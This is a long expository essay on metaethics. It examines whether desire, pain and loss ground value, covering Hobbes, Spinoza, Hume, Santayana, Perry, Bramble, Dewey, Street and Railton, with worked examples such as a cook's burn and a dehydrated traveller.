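# Desire, pain and loss as grounds of value in naturalistic metaethics

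## What it means to ground a judgement of value in impulse

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what people are doing when they call something good or bad, and what, if anything, could make them right. It leaves the question of which things are good to ethics proper. One old family of metaethical theories starts from bodily impulses. Living creatures flinch, crave and recoil long before any of them can think that a thing is good. On these theories, human talk of value grows out of such impulses, or is even about nothing else.

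A cook lays her palm on a hot pan and says, "This burn is bad." Years later she dies, and her brother says, "Her death is a loss." Hardly anyone would dispute either judgement, but it is much harder to say what makes them true. The obvious answer is that the burn is bad because it hurts and she wants it to stop, and that the death is a loss because she wanted to go on living, or because her brother wanted her to. "Because" could mean several things here, and much confusion about impulse and value comes from failing to distinguish them.

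### Causing a judgement, making it true, giving it force

The *origin claim* is that impulses cause our evaluative judgements. It belongs to psychology and biology, and evidence could in principle refute it. The *constitution claim* is that things are good or bad because creatures desire or shun them, a view that the philosopher George Santayana defended. The *authority claim* concerns ideals, meaning standards such as honesty or impartial justice that people try to live up to even when doing so requires sacrifice. According to this claim, an ideal has no force beyond the impulses it expresses, so a person who lost those impulses would have no reason left to honour it.

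The origin claim can be true of a judgement even when the constitution and authority claims are false. Suppose a man opens a packet of old chicken, is disgusted by the smell, and judges, before he has thought about bacteria, that the chicken is bad to eat. The origin claim is true here because his disgust produced the judgement. The constitution claim, applied to disgust, is false because the chicken is bad to eat due to its bacteria, which would make him ill even if a cold had stopped him from smelling it. People can also feel disgust at food that isn't bad to eat, as many do when they gag at a ripe, harmless cheese. The authority claim is false too, because the advice to throw the chicken out applies equally to his flatmate, who has lost her sense of smell and feels no disgust.

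The chicken example shows that a judgement can arise from an impulse while its truth and force come from something else, so the origin claim alone does not establish either of the other two claims. The example does not refute the constitution claim, since a defender can still reply that being ill is bad because the man is averse to it.

The constitution claim also looks far more plausible for "disgusting" than for "bad to eat", since it is hard to see what being disgusting could amount to in a world where nothing ever disgusted anyone. But the claim can be understood in two ways. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, distinguishes theories on which a value word applies to what *causes* a response from theories on which it applies to what *merits* the response. The ripe cheese causes disgust in many people, but a cheesemonger would deny that it merits disgust.

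Philosophers who study the place of feeling in ethics draw similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) uses a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A French handyman spends a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows, gets no lunch and asks for no money, and then watches the neighbour pass up an easy chance to repay him with a diving course. Most readers feel sour towards the neighbour and also think that he acted wrongly. One can ask what explains this thought, what kind of mental state it is, what fact (if any) makes it true, and how anyone could justify it. Sentimentalists, who give feeling the leading role, can offer an answer to each question, and the entry treats these answers as logically independent. The explanatory answer is close to the origin claim, and the answer about facts is close to the constitution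 claim.

The evidence supports the claim that impulse is one major origin of evaluative judgement, but leaves plenty of room for reasoning to be another. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that moral judgements mostly come from quick feelings, and that reasoning comes afterwards to defend them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he points to experiments in which a change of feeling changed people's verdicts, and to people who condemn harmless incest between siblings and then cannot say why. The philosopher Joshua May replies that unrelated feelings, such as disgust from a foul smell in the room, have only small effects on judgement, and that much of what looks like gut reaction is fast, unconscious reasoning about intention and harm. May seems right about the smells, but there is better evidence for the role of feeling. People tend to condemn the very sorts of conduct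 that make them angry, which would be unlikely if feeling played no part in their judgements.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, traces judgements of value further back, to evolution. She lists judgements that recur across times and cultures: that the fact that something helps one survive is a reason in its favour, that one owes more to one's own children than to strangers, and that one should return help. She then reverses each of them. A creature that took danger as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants, and no human society lives by the reversed judgements. Chimpanzees also seem to treat help received as calling for help in return. On Street's account, natural selection influenced these judgements indirectly, by shaping unreflective tendencies that in turn shaped what people affirm when they reflect. Had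 humans evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, their considered views about infanticide would presumably be different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and rests her case on the general outline.

She also argues from the origins of our value judgements to the nature of value, but this argument needs further premises. Suppose that truths about value hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. Either selection had nothing to do with those truths, or it favoured ancestors who could perceive them. In the first case, it would be an astonishing fluke if our judgements matched the truths, which she compares to a boat drifting to Bermuda on wind and tide. She thinks the second option is poor science, because a simpler hypothesis explains why the judgements spread. They linked circumstances to useful responses, whether or not they were true.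 Someone who rejects her conclusion can accept everything she writes about the lions and dispute one of these later steps.

### Impulse, desire, aversion, valence

An *impulse* is a felt or bodily push towards or away from something, before reflection. The cook's hand jerking away from the pan is one of the simplest cases. Street describes richer ones, which she calls basic evaluative tendencies. A bird feels some pull to feed its chicks, and a chimpanzee experiences a threat to its young as demanding a response, though neither needs words for this.

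An *evaluative judgement* is a judgement that something is good, bad, better, worse or a reason for acting. As Street understands it, the full human form of such a judgement includes the ability to step back and question it. A cook who burns her hand catching a hot pan has this ability, though her hand does not, and she may decide that the burn was worth it to stop the pan from falling on her son.

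*Desire* and *aversion* here mean being for or against something in a way that tends to move one to act. This follows the most common theory of desire, though there are many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She is disposed to make some, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it, and believes that tea would be a good idea. Theorists disagree about which of these is essential to desire. Those who pick action have to add that the person acts on what she *believes* will get her the thing, since otherwise a woman disposed to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. They also have trouble with idle wishes that no action could satisfy, such as the wish never to have been born. Theorists who pick pleasure can account for the desires of a creature that feels but cannot move. "Tends to" is deliberately loose, so that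 the definition includes someone who wants a thing badly but can do nothing about it.

Desires can also last longer than impulses. The same entry distinguishes occurrent desires, which are active in a person's mind now, from standing desires, which can be inactive for months. The brother's desire that his sister should live was a standing one, so he still had it when he was asleep or thinking about football. An impulse is a felt or bodily push, and it ends when the push does. A theory that grounds value in what people feel at the moment therefore implies something very different about her death from one that grounds it in what they stably want.

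*Valence* is how pleasant (positive) or unpleasant (negative) an experience is. The burn has strongly negative valence. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, cautions against treating valence and desire as the same thing, as some philosophers do. On his account, valence enters into nearly all decision making, and affective desires, the ones bound up with pleasure and displeasure, are quite distinct from goals. Philosophers often conflate these desires with goals, but a person can have the goal of renewing a passport without feeling any pleasure at the prospect.

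What follows relies mainly on the contrast between an impulse and a considered desire, which is one a person still has after thinking it over. Someone woken at three in the morning by a drunken reveller wants to yell out of the window, but he also wants not to act on that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to illustrate what Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The second-order desire is not necessarily the wiser one. He may hold back because he wants to be a tolerant neighbour, or only because he is afraid of a rock through the glass, and that fear may be as unreflective as the urge to yell. For a desire to be considered, the person must have given some thought to what it is for and what satisfying it would mean giving up. Any theory that bases value on considered desire has difficulty saying how much thought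 is needed, and of what kind.

### Where the theories of value divide

*Naturalism*, in the broad sense, is the view that value, if there is any, belongs to the world the sciences study. A naturalist has to explain why the burn is bad without appealing to a supernatural lawgiver or a separate realm of values, and has to respond to arguments from David Hume and G. E. Moore that no description of the facts settles a question of value. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) uses "moral naturalist" for someone who believes that moral facts are natural and that they hold whatever anyone's beliefs or attitudes may be. Anti-realists deny that any moral facts are independent of attitudes in this way, but the entry says they are usually naturalists in the broad sense too. It also says that nobody has a tidy account of "natural",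 because the usual definition is "what scientific methods tell us about" and philosophers of science disagree about which methods those are.

*Realism about value* is the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes. Street counts desires and unreflective tendencies among those attitudes, as well as judgements. In her example, Hitler's depravity depended on what he valued, because a man who valued peace would not have been depraved in that way. But the realist holds that, given what Hitler did value, he was depraved regardless of what he or anyone else thinks about it. Likewise, a realist about the burn holds that its badness does not depend on the cook's being against it.

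The line between realism and its rivals is less clear than it looks. A class handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), objects to a close variant of this definition. Suppose someone thinks that a person's life goes well exactly when she gets what she wants, and that this principle is true whatever anyone feels about it. Each particular good then depends on a desire, but the principle does not. Street's wording seems to exclude this view from realism, yet it is hard to see why a realist should have to give it up. Someone can hold the constitution claim and still think that one fact about value does not depend on any desire.

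*Constructivism* is the view that a value claim is true when it follows from the standpoint of a creature that already values things. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, finds the idea compelling but unclear, since it leaves open what such a standpoint contains and how anything follows from it. The view allows people to be wrong about their own reasons. A man who values his health but smokes without a qualm has a reason to stop, even if he doesn't think so, because that reason follows from the value he places on his health. Street stresses that a constructivist can agree that a judgement's truth does not depend on someone making that judgement. The constructivist denies only that its truth could be independent of the whole set of attitudes the person holds or would hold on reflection. So the constitution claim, in this form, does not imply that a person's strongest impulse settles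 what is valuable.

Not all constructivists ground value in impulse, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes a Kantian branch on which moral reasons come from the nature of rational agency and do not depend on desire. Christine Korsgaard, its best-known living defender, also challenges realists to explain why, if it is a fact that deception is wrong, knowing that fact should compel anyone to stop deceiving. Her answer is that reflective agents can step back from a desire and ask whether to endorse it, and that they are bound by the principle they endorse. Whether or not that answer works, her question matters because an account of what makes a value judgement true may still not explain why anyone should act on it.

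By contrast, error theorists hold that value judgements are attempts to state facts, but that no facts make them true. *Error theory* adds that this applies to all facts, whether objective or not. Expressivists explain the meaning of value words through the attitudes speakers express with them, such as being against the burn.

### Why pain and loss are the hard cases

Pain looks like a sensation that is bad in itself. The cook does not seem to need a theory, a culture or even a considered opinion to be right that the burn on her palm is bad. If that appearance is correct, the constitution claim gets the explanation backwards, and she wants the burn to stop because it is bad. Yet pain also seems to be the case that best supports the constitution claim, because it is so hard to imagine agony that nobody minded. Whether pain supports or undermines the claim depends partly on what its unpleasantness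 consists in, and there are several rival theories of that. Street treats pain as an objection that she has to answer.

A loss need not be felt. Suppose a woman died in her sleep, without pain, and her brother was at sea and heard nothing for a month. It would be strange to say that her death became a loss only when the letter reached him, and stranger to say that there would have been no loss if he had drowned on the voyage. Evolution may well explain why people grieve, as Street suggests when she asks why parents see the death of their offspring as a horror. That explanation leaves open what the dead woman lost, or whether she can lose anything once she has no desires for her death to frustrate.

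These cases pull a theory of value in opposite directions, since one seems to consist entirely of feeling and the other can occur without it. They raise questions that anyone who grounds value in impulse has to address. If wanting a thing makes it good, how could anyone want the wrong thing? Can facts about nerves and behaviour, however many, establish that something is bad? Would the burn be bad if the cook did not mind it? Who suffers a loss that nobody feels? Does a plant, which keeps itself alive presumably without feeling anything, have a good of its own? By what standard could anyone judge an artificial agent's goals if no hunger or pain lay behind them? And if honesty and justice began as bodily impulses, what reason does a person who no longer feels those impulses have to be honest or just?

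## The theory that desire makes things valuable

People usually explain a desire by pointing to something good about its object. For example, a woman on a train wants the window seat because the view is good. The constitution claim, taken as a general theory of value, reverses this explanation. On this theory, the view is good because she or somebody else likes such views, and if nobody cared about views, the window seat would be no better than the aisle seat.

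### Hobbes, Spinoza and Hume

Thomas Hobbes tried to explain value by the movements of bodies. In *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions, Commonly Called the Passions*, the sixth chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), he reasons that walking and speaking must begin with movements inside the body that are too small to see. He calls these movements "endeavour". Endeavour towards a thing is appetite or desire, and endeavour away from it is aversion. A man calls whatever he desires good and whatever he hates evil. Hobbes adds that nothing is good or evil "simply and absolutely", because people cannot get a common rule from the objects themselves. When they want different things, they can get one only from a sovereign or from an arbitrator they agree to accept.

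What people *call* good would not establish the theory by itself. A toddler may call every large animal a cow, but that doesn't make a horse a cow. Hobbes needs the further claim that there is nothing in the objects for people to be right or wrong about. His closest support for it in this chapter is that appetites vary. A man's body changes all the time, so the same things can't always attract him, and all men are even less likely to want the same thing.

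Benedict de Spinoza defines desire as appetite that a person is conscious of. In his *Ethics* (1677), he argues that we judge a thing good because we want it, and never want it because we judge it good. He thinks people miss this because they notice their appetites but not what causes them. An infant believes that it freely desires milk, and a drunk man believes that he is freely saying things he will wish he had not said once he is sober. For Spinoza, appetite arises from each thing's striving to keep itself in existence, so it comes before any opinion about what is good.

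Taken strictly, this is an origin claim, since it explains why we *judge* things good. Spinoza comes closer to the constitution claim in the fourth part of the *Ethics*, where he denies that "good" and "bad" stand for any positive quality in things. Music, for example, is good for a melancholy man, bad for a man in mourning, and neither for a deaf man. Yet he keeps the words, and redefines the good as what we certainly know to be useful in approaching a model of human nature that we have set before ourselves. However strongly a man craves brandy, and so judges it good, it is bad by this definition if he knows that it keeps him from becoming the sort of person he is trying to be.

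David Hume explained moral value mainly through approval, a feeling about people's characters and actions that can conflict with what one wants for oneself. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he asks readers to examine a wilful murder from every side. He says they will find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but won't find the vice until they look into themselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. He compares virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind.

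Someone might answer that the vice lies in how the facts are related. Hume tests this on ingratitude in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix he published in 1751. When one person shows goodwill and the other returns ill will, their attitudes are contrary. But they are just as contrary when someone returns goodwill for ill will, which we often admire. An opponent can fairly object that this relation is too coarse, because repaying good with ill is a different relation from repaying ill with good. Hume would then ask why the first is bad and the second is not. He thinks that once a person knows every circumstance and relation, there is nothing more for reasoning to establish, and the blame that follows comes from feeling.

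Hume also sees that if virtue is whatever pleases us, a good bottle of wine might count as virtuous. He answers that pleasures differ in kind, and that moral approval arises only when we consider a character in general, leaving our own interest aside. A listener with a fine ear can admit that his enemy has a musical voice. Similarly, a soldier can admire the courage of the man shooting at him while wishing the man were a coward. Hobbes's account has more trouble with this case because the soldier hates the courage he admires.

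### Santayana's argument about weighing

Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. Chains of reasons like this seem to stop at pleasure and pain, which Hume calls the chief spring of the human mind in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*. He thinks that without them we would be largely incapable of desire. Hedonists go further and hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. George Santayana, writing at the start of the twentieth century, thought that hedonists stopped one step too early.

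Santayana denied that pleasure and pain are the ultimate sources of value, but he thought hedonists were more honest than more edifying moralists, because conduct that brought no satisfaction and prevented no pain would have nothing to justify it. A person who discovers that a cherished plan will end mostly in suffering immediately desires it less, and Santayana regarded this change as the work of conscience.

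Part of his case is that a future pleasure cannot motivate anyone, because it does not exist yet. A person acts because an imagined object attracts her now. A woman training for a marathon will feel elated at the finish because she wanted to get there, whereas someone who had never cared about the race would feel only sore. The pursuit has to exist first, and it determines which states will count as satisfaction. This seems right about the pleasures of achievement. It fits sensory pleasures and pains less well, because a man can enjoy an unexpected smell of lilac without having pursued anything, and the cook's burn began to hurt without frustrating any project of hers.

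The rest of his case concerns measurement. Most lives and choices mix pleasure with pain, so judging them requires comparing the two by a single standard. Even if we could add up all the pleasures into one total and all the pains into another, pleasure and pain would still be two things, and neither can be the standard for judging the other. The standard must therefore come from elsewhere.

Santayana's example is the poet Petrarch's saying that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain. Suppose that each pleasure is as intense as the pain. A more cheerful person might subtract one from a thousand and conclude that a life containing them all is 999 units better than nothing. This assumes that one pleasure exactly makes up for one pain. For Petrarch, it would take at least 1,000 pleasures to make up for one pain, and perhaps no number would be enough, since Santayana reads him as holding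 that a single pang ruins the whole. Santayana finds nothing in the experiences themselves that could settle the disagreement. He calls both verdicts equally irrational and concludes that the only possible criterion is the will that chooses between the pleasures and pains, or between mixtures of them.

A hedonist can object that pleasure and pain lie on one scale, as hot and cold do. If valence is a single scale with a neutral point, then the experiences do fix *r*, and Petrarch is wrong. Santayana replies that we can judge the intensity of a pleasure or a pain only by how strongly the thought of it moves the will. That goes too far, since a person can tell that a toothache is duller than a burn without choosing between them. But it is much less clear how anyone could discover, without consulting a preference, that a certain pain is exactly as large as a certain pleasure, so the hedonist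 still has to explain what sets the exchange rate.

Santayana's argument has a bigger gap further on. A criterion can be a test for whether something is so, or it can be what makes it so. A jury's verdict may be the only test of guilt that a court has, but juries still convict innocent people. Suppose a woman would accept an hour of dental surgery in exchange for a week in Venice. Her choice shows how she weighs the two, and it may be the best evidence available that the trip is worth the surgery. To conclude that her choice *makes* the trip worth it, Santayana would need to show that there is no separate fact about the trip's worth for her to get wrong.

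Santayana's own remarks about memory make that hard to show. To compare two experiences, a person has to think of at least one of them while not having it, and the thought may attract or repel her far less than the experience did. People laugh at the miseries of their childhood, and seasickness and the pain of childbirth fade from memory once they are over. Santayana says that all such comparisons involve an injustice, which reason can reduce by gathering evidence but can never remove. He therefore assumes that the pain of childbirth had a certain value while it lasted, and that a later judgement can misstate it. Presumably he would add that the woman's will during labour gave the pain that value. In that case, her will has valued the same pain twice, and he treats the first valuation as the standard for the second. A person's will at the time of comparison can then misjudge past and future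 goods, even if every good gets its value from some will.

### Any interest whatever

Ralph Barton Perry gave the theory its most general definition in *General Theory of Value* (1926). On his definition, anything has value when someone takes any kind of interest in it. By "interest" he means any attitude of being for or against something, so desire and liking give a thing positive value, while aversion and dislike give it negative value. He compares this to how anything becomes a target when someone aims at it.

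Perry's definition makes value very common. Used bus tickets have value if a man collects them, and so does a blue cup if a child will drink only from it. This result is defensible, since the tickets matter to the collector, and his wife has some reason not to throw them out that she would not have if he had merely left them in a coat. The definition covers only whether a thing has value. Perry ranks interests to determine how much value it has compared with other things.

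The theory is harder to accept when the interest is cruel. A torturer takes an interest in his victim's screams, so by Perry's definition the screams have positive value. They also have negative value, because the victim desperately wants the torture to stop. Perry can add that the victim's interest outweighs the torturer's, but many people would deny that there is anything to weigh, because they think the torturer's enjoyment adds no positive value at all.

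A defender of Perry could say that "the screams have value" only reports that the torturer values them, which is true and harmless. But if calling a thing valuable only reports that somebody is for it, then its value gives nobody else a reason to do anything, and the collector's wife no longer has even a modest reason to take the bus tickets into account. Hume can avoid this difficulty because, on his view, the moral verdict comes from someone who considers the torturer's character without any personal stake, and such a spectator feels horror. But this means Hume does not let every interest count towards the verdict.

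### What the theory explains

The theory can explain why value moves people. If being good is a matter of being wanted, people will tend to pursue what they find good. Someone who thinks of goodness as a fact like any other has to explain why learning it should move anyone to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* lays out the underlying argument in two premises: moral distinctions can influence what people do, and reason alone cannot. It follows that moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. This conclusion is only about how people draw moral distinctions, and it allows that they may do so by reason and desire together.

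The theory also fits the fact that the same thing can be good for one creature and bad for another. A rotting carcass attracts a vulture and disgusts a hiker, and neither seems to be mistaken. On this theory, neither is, because each creature's own appetites make the carcass good or bad for it. But hedonists can also explain the difference, by saying that only pleasure is good in itself and that different things please different animals. And some variation has little to do with desire. Insulin is good for a diabetic and dangerous for most other people because of how their bodies work, whether or not any of them wants it.

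A landslide on a planet of bare rock that no creature ever sees seems neither good nor bad. Hume makes a similar point about beauty. He says Euclid described every property of the circle without mentioning its beauty, because the beauty is an effect the circle has on a mind. Santayana argues that if we lost all emotional response, the world would stay the same but we could no longer assign it value, just as people without eyes could not assign it colour.

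The rocky planet example is good evidence against the view that beautiful things have value even if no one ever sees them. But removing all feeling removes both desire and pleasure, so the example cannot show which of the two was the source of value. Separating them would require imagining a creature that feels pleasure or pain but wants nothing, and people's intuitions about such a creature are much less firm.

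### Evaluating first

Ben Bramble's *Evaluative Beliefs First* argues the reverse, that we want things only because we first think them good. On his view, each of us wants just one thing for its own sake, which is that things go better rather than worse. Every other desire combines this one with a belief that some particular thing would be good in some way. A desire for tea, for example, is this basic desire plus the belief that having tea would be good. "Good" here means good for the world, considered impersonally. A person can have the basic desire without knowing which things are good, just as someone can want the best candidate to get the job without knowing who that is.

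Bramble agrees with Hume that a belief about value would not move a being who cared about nothing, but he holds that every creature with desires cares about the good. The fact that value moves people therefore supports his theory about as much as it supports Hobbes's.

Bramble draws his positive evidence mainly from pleasure and pain. They are the first things human beings care about, and he thinks they are the only things most other animals ever care about. He explains this by saying that pleasure is the most obviously good thing there is and pain the most obviously bad, so even a simple mind can recognise them. Only human beings, such as certain monks and yogis, ever stop caring about their own pleasure and pain, and he thinks this is because they are clever enough to come to believe that such feelings don't matter. He also suggests that consciousness spread because creatures that felt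 pleasure and pain encountered something of value, began to think in terms of good and bad, and so became able to desire. Once injury hurt and nutritious food tasted pleasant, these creatures did better than their rivals.

Much of this evidence can be interpreted in other ways. A bird that feeds its chicks seems to care about something besides its own comfort, and to say it feeds them for the pleasure of doing so assumes the theory. Some philosophers think an experience counts as unpleasant partly because the creature is averse to it. If they are right, the near-universal aversion to pain is unsurprising.

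The obvious objection to Bramble is that people sometimes want things they don't think are good, and fail to want things they do think are good. Bramble replies that wanting something differs from *feeling like* it, which is vividly anticipating pleasure or relief from it. A patient can want to go to the dentist without feeling like it, and someone can feel like smashing icicles, or hitting an opponent with a squash racquet, without wanting to. If the player does hit his opponent, Bramble suggests, stress had momentarily crowded out his sense of how bad it would be.

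The distinction between wanting and feeling like is useful, and it handles the dentist case well. But if someone feels drawn to a thing without thinking it good, Bramble can say that this isn't a real desire, and if the person acts on it, he can say that they must have briefly believed it was good. It is hard to see what behaviour could then count against his view. His account of temptation is more persuasive. Alex, who is on a diet, is offered chocolate cake, and as he imagines eating it, he notices that he is starting to believe one slice would be fine. For Bramble, willpower is the effort to hold on to the earlier judgement, like trying to remember a phone number while friends shout other numbers. Many dieters will recognise this, though others will insist that they ate the cake while knowing they shouldn't.

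Bramble concludes more broadly that everyone has a reason to treat others well, even a man who cares nothing for his neighbour, since the neighbour's well-being is good and the man necessarily cares about the good. He admits that this will not satisfy people who think the reason would exist whatever anyone desired. He also concludes that evaluative beliefs probably come from contact with real value if they come before desires. This does not follow, because natural selection could have given animals evaluative beliefs directly for their usefulness, and Street's argument about evolution would then apply to those beliefs just as it does to desires.

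### Hunger, an infant's pain and a taste for coffee

In the second book of the *Treatise*, Hume holds that desire generally arises from good, by which he means pleasure, but he makes an exception for hunger, lust, a few other appetites, and the wish that one's friends be happy and one's enemies suffer. He says these come from an instinct that nobody can explain, and that they "produce good and evil, and proceed not from them". Hunger largely fits this account. Bread attracts a person before lunch but not an hour later, although her opinion of bread hasn't changed. A newborn turns towards the breast before it has ever tasted milk, so it can hardly be acting on a belief that milk is good.

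Bramble could say that the newborn's turning is only a reflex, and that desire begins when the infant finds its hunger unpleasant and relief from it good. That would keep his theory consistent, but he would be conceding that an impulse moved the infant towards food before any evaluation did. His view that evaluation comes before desire better fits a patient with a fever who has no appetite but makes himself finish a bowl of soup because he thinks it will do him good. If the patient wants the soup at all, he wants it because of that judgement.

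Suppose a nurse pricks a two-day-old baby's heel to take blood, and the baby screams and pulls its foot away. On Bramble's theory, the baby wants the pain to stop because it believes that the pain is bad. But a belief about what makes the world worse seems too sophisticated for a newborn. Bramble requires much less of animals, only a hazy awareness that something awful is going on, and he would presumably require no more of a baby. But such a hazy awareness is hard to tell apart from the pain simply feeling awful, or from the baby being against it. If that is all the "evaluative belief" amounts to, Hobbes could accept it under the name of aversion.

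The example of the baby doesn't establish Hobbes's view, however, because the badness of the pain seems to come before the aversion, as it does with the cook's burn. A third order is therefore possible, in which the bad feeling comes first and produces the aversion, and the belief that pain is bad forms years later. If that order is correct, Bramble is wrong about which mental state comes first, and the constitution claim may be wrong as well.

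An acquired taste is a fairer test of the two sides. A student finds coffee bitter and nasty but drinks it every morning with friends she likes, and after a few months she wants it even when she is alone. Spinoza explains how this can happen. If a person experiences something indifferent together with something pleasant, the indifferent thing can later cause pleasure or desire by itself. Spinoza concludes that anything can "accidentally" become an object of desire. Hobbes also thinks that, apart from a few inborn appetites such as hunger, people learn what they want by trying things. On this account, the student judged coffee good only after she had come to want it. If she loses the taste during an illness, nobody will think she has made a mistake about coffee.

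Another student sets out to like coffee. She has noticed that people whose judgement she trusts get something out of good coffee, so she keeps tasting until she can tell one bean from another and enjoys the difference. She thought there was something worth liking before she liked it, and she would describe the result as a discovery. Bramble's order is the natural one here. A defender of the desire theory can point out that she must have wanted something at the start, such as new pleasures or the good opinion of her friends. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why she thought learning to like coffee was more worth the effort than learning to like chewing pencils.

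People acquire a taste for cigarettes in much the same way as the first student acquired hers. Their first cigarettes make them cough, but they enjoy the company, and after some months they want to smoke and find it hard to give up. If wanting a thing is enough to make it good, then cigarettes become good for them at about that time.

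## How a desire can be mistaken

If a smoker's craving makes cigarettes good for him, it is hard to see how smoking one could be a mistake. If he also wants healthy lungs, the cigarette is bad for him too. But then he only has two conflicting desires, and nothing in the theory so far implies that either is wrong.

Most people think that desires can go wrong more seriously than this, and defenders of the constitution claim tend to agree. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail, so she wants something that would not benefit her. Sobel also considers someone who would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it, and so may have no desire for something that would benefit them.

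Many defenders respond with *idealisation*, which replaces a person's actual desires with those they would have if they were better informed or more coherent. It is difficult to do this without relying on a standard of value independent of desire.

### Prizing and appraising

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that the verb "to value" covers two activities. In the chapter "Educational Values" of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he distinguished cherishing a thing from judging its worth compared with something else. *Theory of Valuation* (1939) calls these prizing and appraising. Prizing is personal and usually involves emotion. Appraising means rating a thing by its relations to other things, including what it takes to get it and what will follow.

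Suppose a woman falls in love with a farmhouse for sale. She prizes it as soon as she sees it, and appraises it when she finds out that the roof leaks and that, with a two-hour drive to work, she would hardly see her children during the week. By then she may no longer want the house, or may want it only as a place to retire to.

Dewey illustrates the need for appraisal with a comic story by Charles Lamb. Some villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside it, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want more. The villagers are ridiculous because they give up so much for a dinner, and Dewey argues that they would not be ridiculous if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means.

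But the loss of a house counts against the dinner only because the villagers also care about having somewhere to live. In this case, the villagers learn from appraisal that having pork means losing a house, but the standard by which they judge that loss comes from other things they prize. Dewey's earlier chapter supports this reading, since he denies there that things valued for their own sake are, as such, objects of judgement or open to comparison.

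In Dewey's defence, appraisal can revise a person's desires as well as apply new facts to them. The woman might realise, while working out the drive to the farmhouse, that she cares about her evenings with her children far more than she had thought. This looks like progress. But she might instead buy the house, get used to the long drive, and gradually stop minding that she misses those evenings. In both cases she would have learned a great deal about the conditions and consequences of her choice, and the distinction between prizing and appraising does not explain why only the first change seems an improvement. Dewey can show that the villagers are making a mistake, but he would have much more trouble showing that a man who cared only about pork was making one.

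### Perry's seven ways to compare interests

Perry counts anything that someone takes an interest in as valuable, so on his theory people go wrong mainly by choosing a lesser good over a greater one. His lecture *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, from the later series *Realms of Value*, lists seven respects in which one interest can exceed another: preference, intensity, strength, duration, number, enlightenment and inclusiveness. Preference and intensity compare the objects of a single interest, such as the foods one man has an appetite for. Strength compares one person's interests by which one wins when they compete for his energy. Duration, number and enlightenment can compare different people's interests.

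These rankings can conflict even in one man's choice of supper. Owen always chooses liver over an omelette when he can have either, so liver is better by the standard of preference. But last Thursday he missed lunch, and that evening he ate an omelette with a far more intense appetite than he ever has for liver on Sundays, when he fills up on bread first. By the standard of intensity, Thursday's omelette was better than Sunday's liver. Owen also has gout. A large plate of liver will keep him awake with a painful foot and stop him from going for a walk on Monday, whereas an omelette will satisfy his appetite less but let him sleep and walk. By the standard of number, the omelette is better because it serves three of his interests and the liver serves one.

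Perry does not think anyone can combine such results into one total. That would require deciding, for example, how much intensity is worth how much duration, and he thinks any such weighting would be arbitrary or would reflect some further interest. He instead compares interests by inclusiveness. A set of interests exceeds any part of itself by every measure, because it contains that part and something more. If a small helping of liver would fully satisfy Owen's appetite without hurting his foot, it would serve every interest that the large plate serves, as well as his interests in sleeping and walking. It would therefore be better, without any need to weigh his interests against each other.

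Now suppose even a mouthful of liver brings on the gout. Owen has to choose between the liver, which satisfies his appetite fully, and the omelette, which satisfies it less but also lets him sleep and walk. Neither option includes everything the other offers, so inclusiveness cannot rank them. Perry wants this standard to explain why a person's considered will, which takes account of all his interests, has a better claim than any one appetite. Owen's considered will may well take account of his love of liver and still choose the omelette, but that leaves the love of liver unsatisfied. The argument that the whole exceeds the part works only if the whole still contains the part. Inclusiveness therefore gives a firm answer only where nothing has to be given up, and most hard choices require giving something up.

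Perry's standard of enlightenment comes closest to the idea of a mistaken desire. If Owen does not know that liver causes his gout, Perry ranks his desire for liver lower than an interest free from error. Yet Perry insists that an interest based on error is still an interest and that its object is still good. He also denies that better information would remove every bad aim, remarking that a wolf is no less intelligent than a sheep.

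### The dehydrated traveller

Peter Railton argues in *Moral Realism* (1986) that a person's present wants cannot settle what is good for him, since people often want things they would regret seeking if they knew more about them. He imagines an actual person, A, and a version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and surroundings. On his account, a thing is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing that A+ were about to find himself in A's position.

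It matters that A+ is choosing for A. A+ already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but A might benefit greatly from learning something.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable, has an upset stomach and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that clear fluids would soon restore Lonnie and even relieve his homesickness, and exactly how unappealing Lonnie would find them. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, and his craving for milk is a mistake.

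Railton adds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the fluids good, and that these facts also explain the adviser's wish. The wish itself does not make the fluids good. He compares the adviser to a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and conditions and gives a sample of uranium a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. Those laws and conditions make the chance one in five, and her opinion only reflects it.

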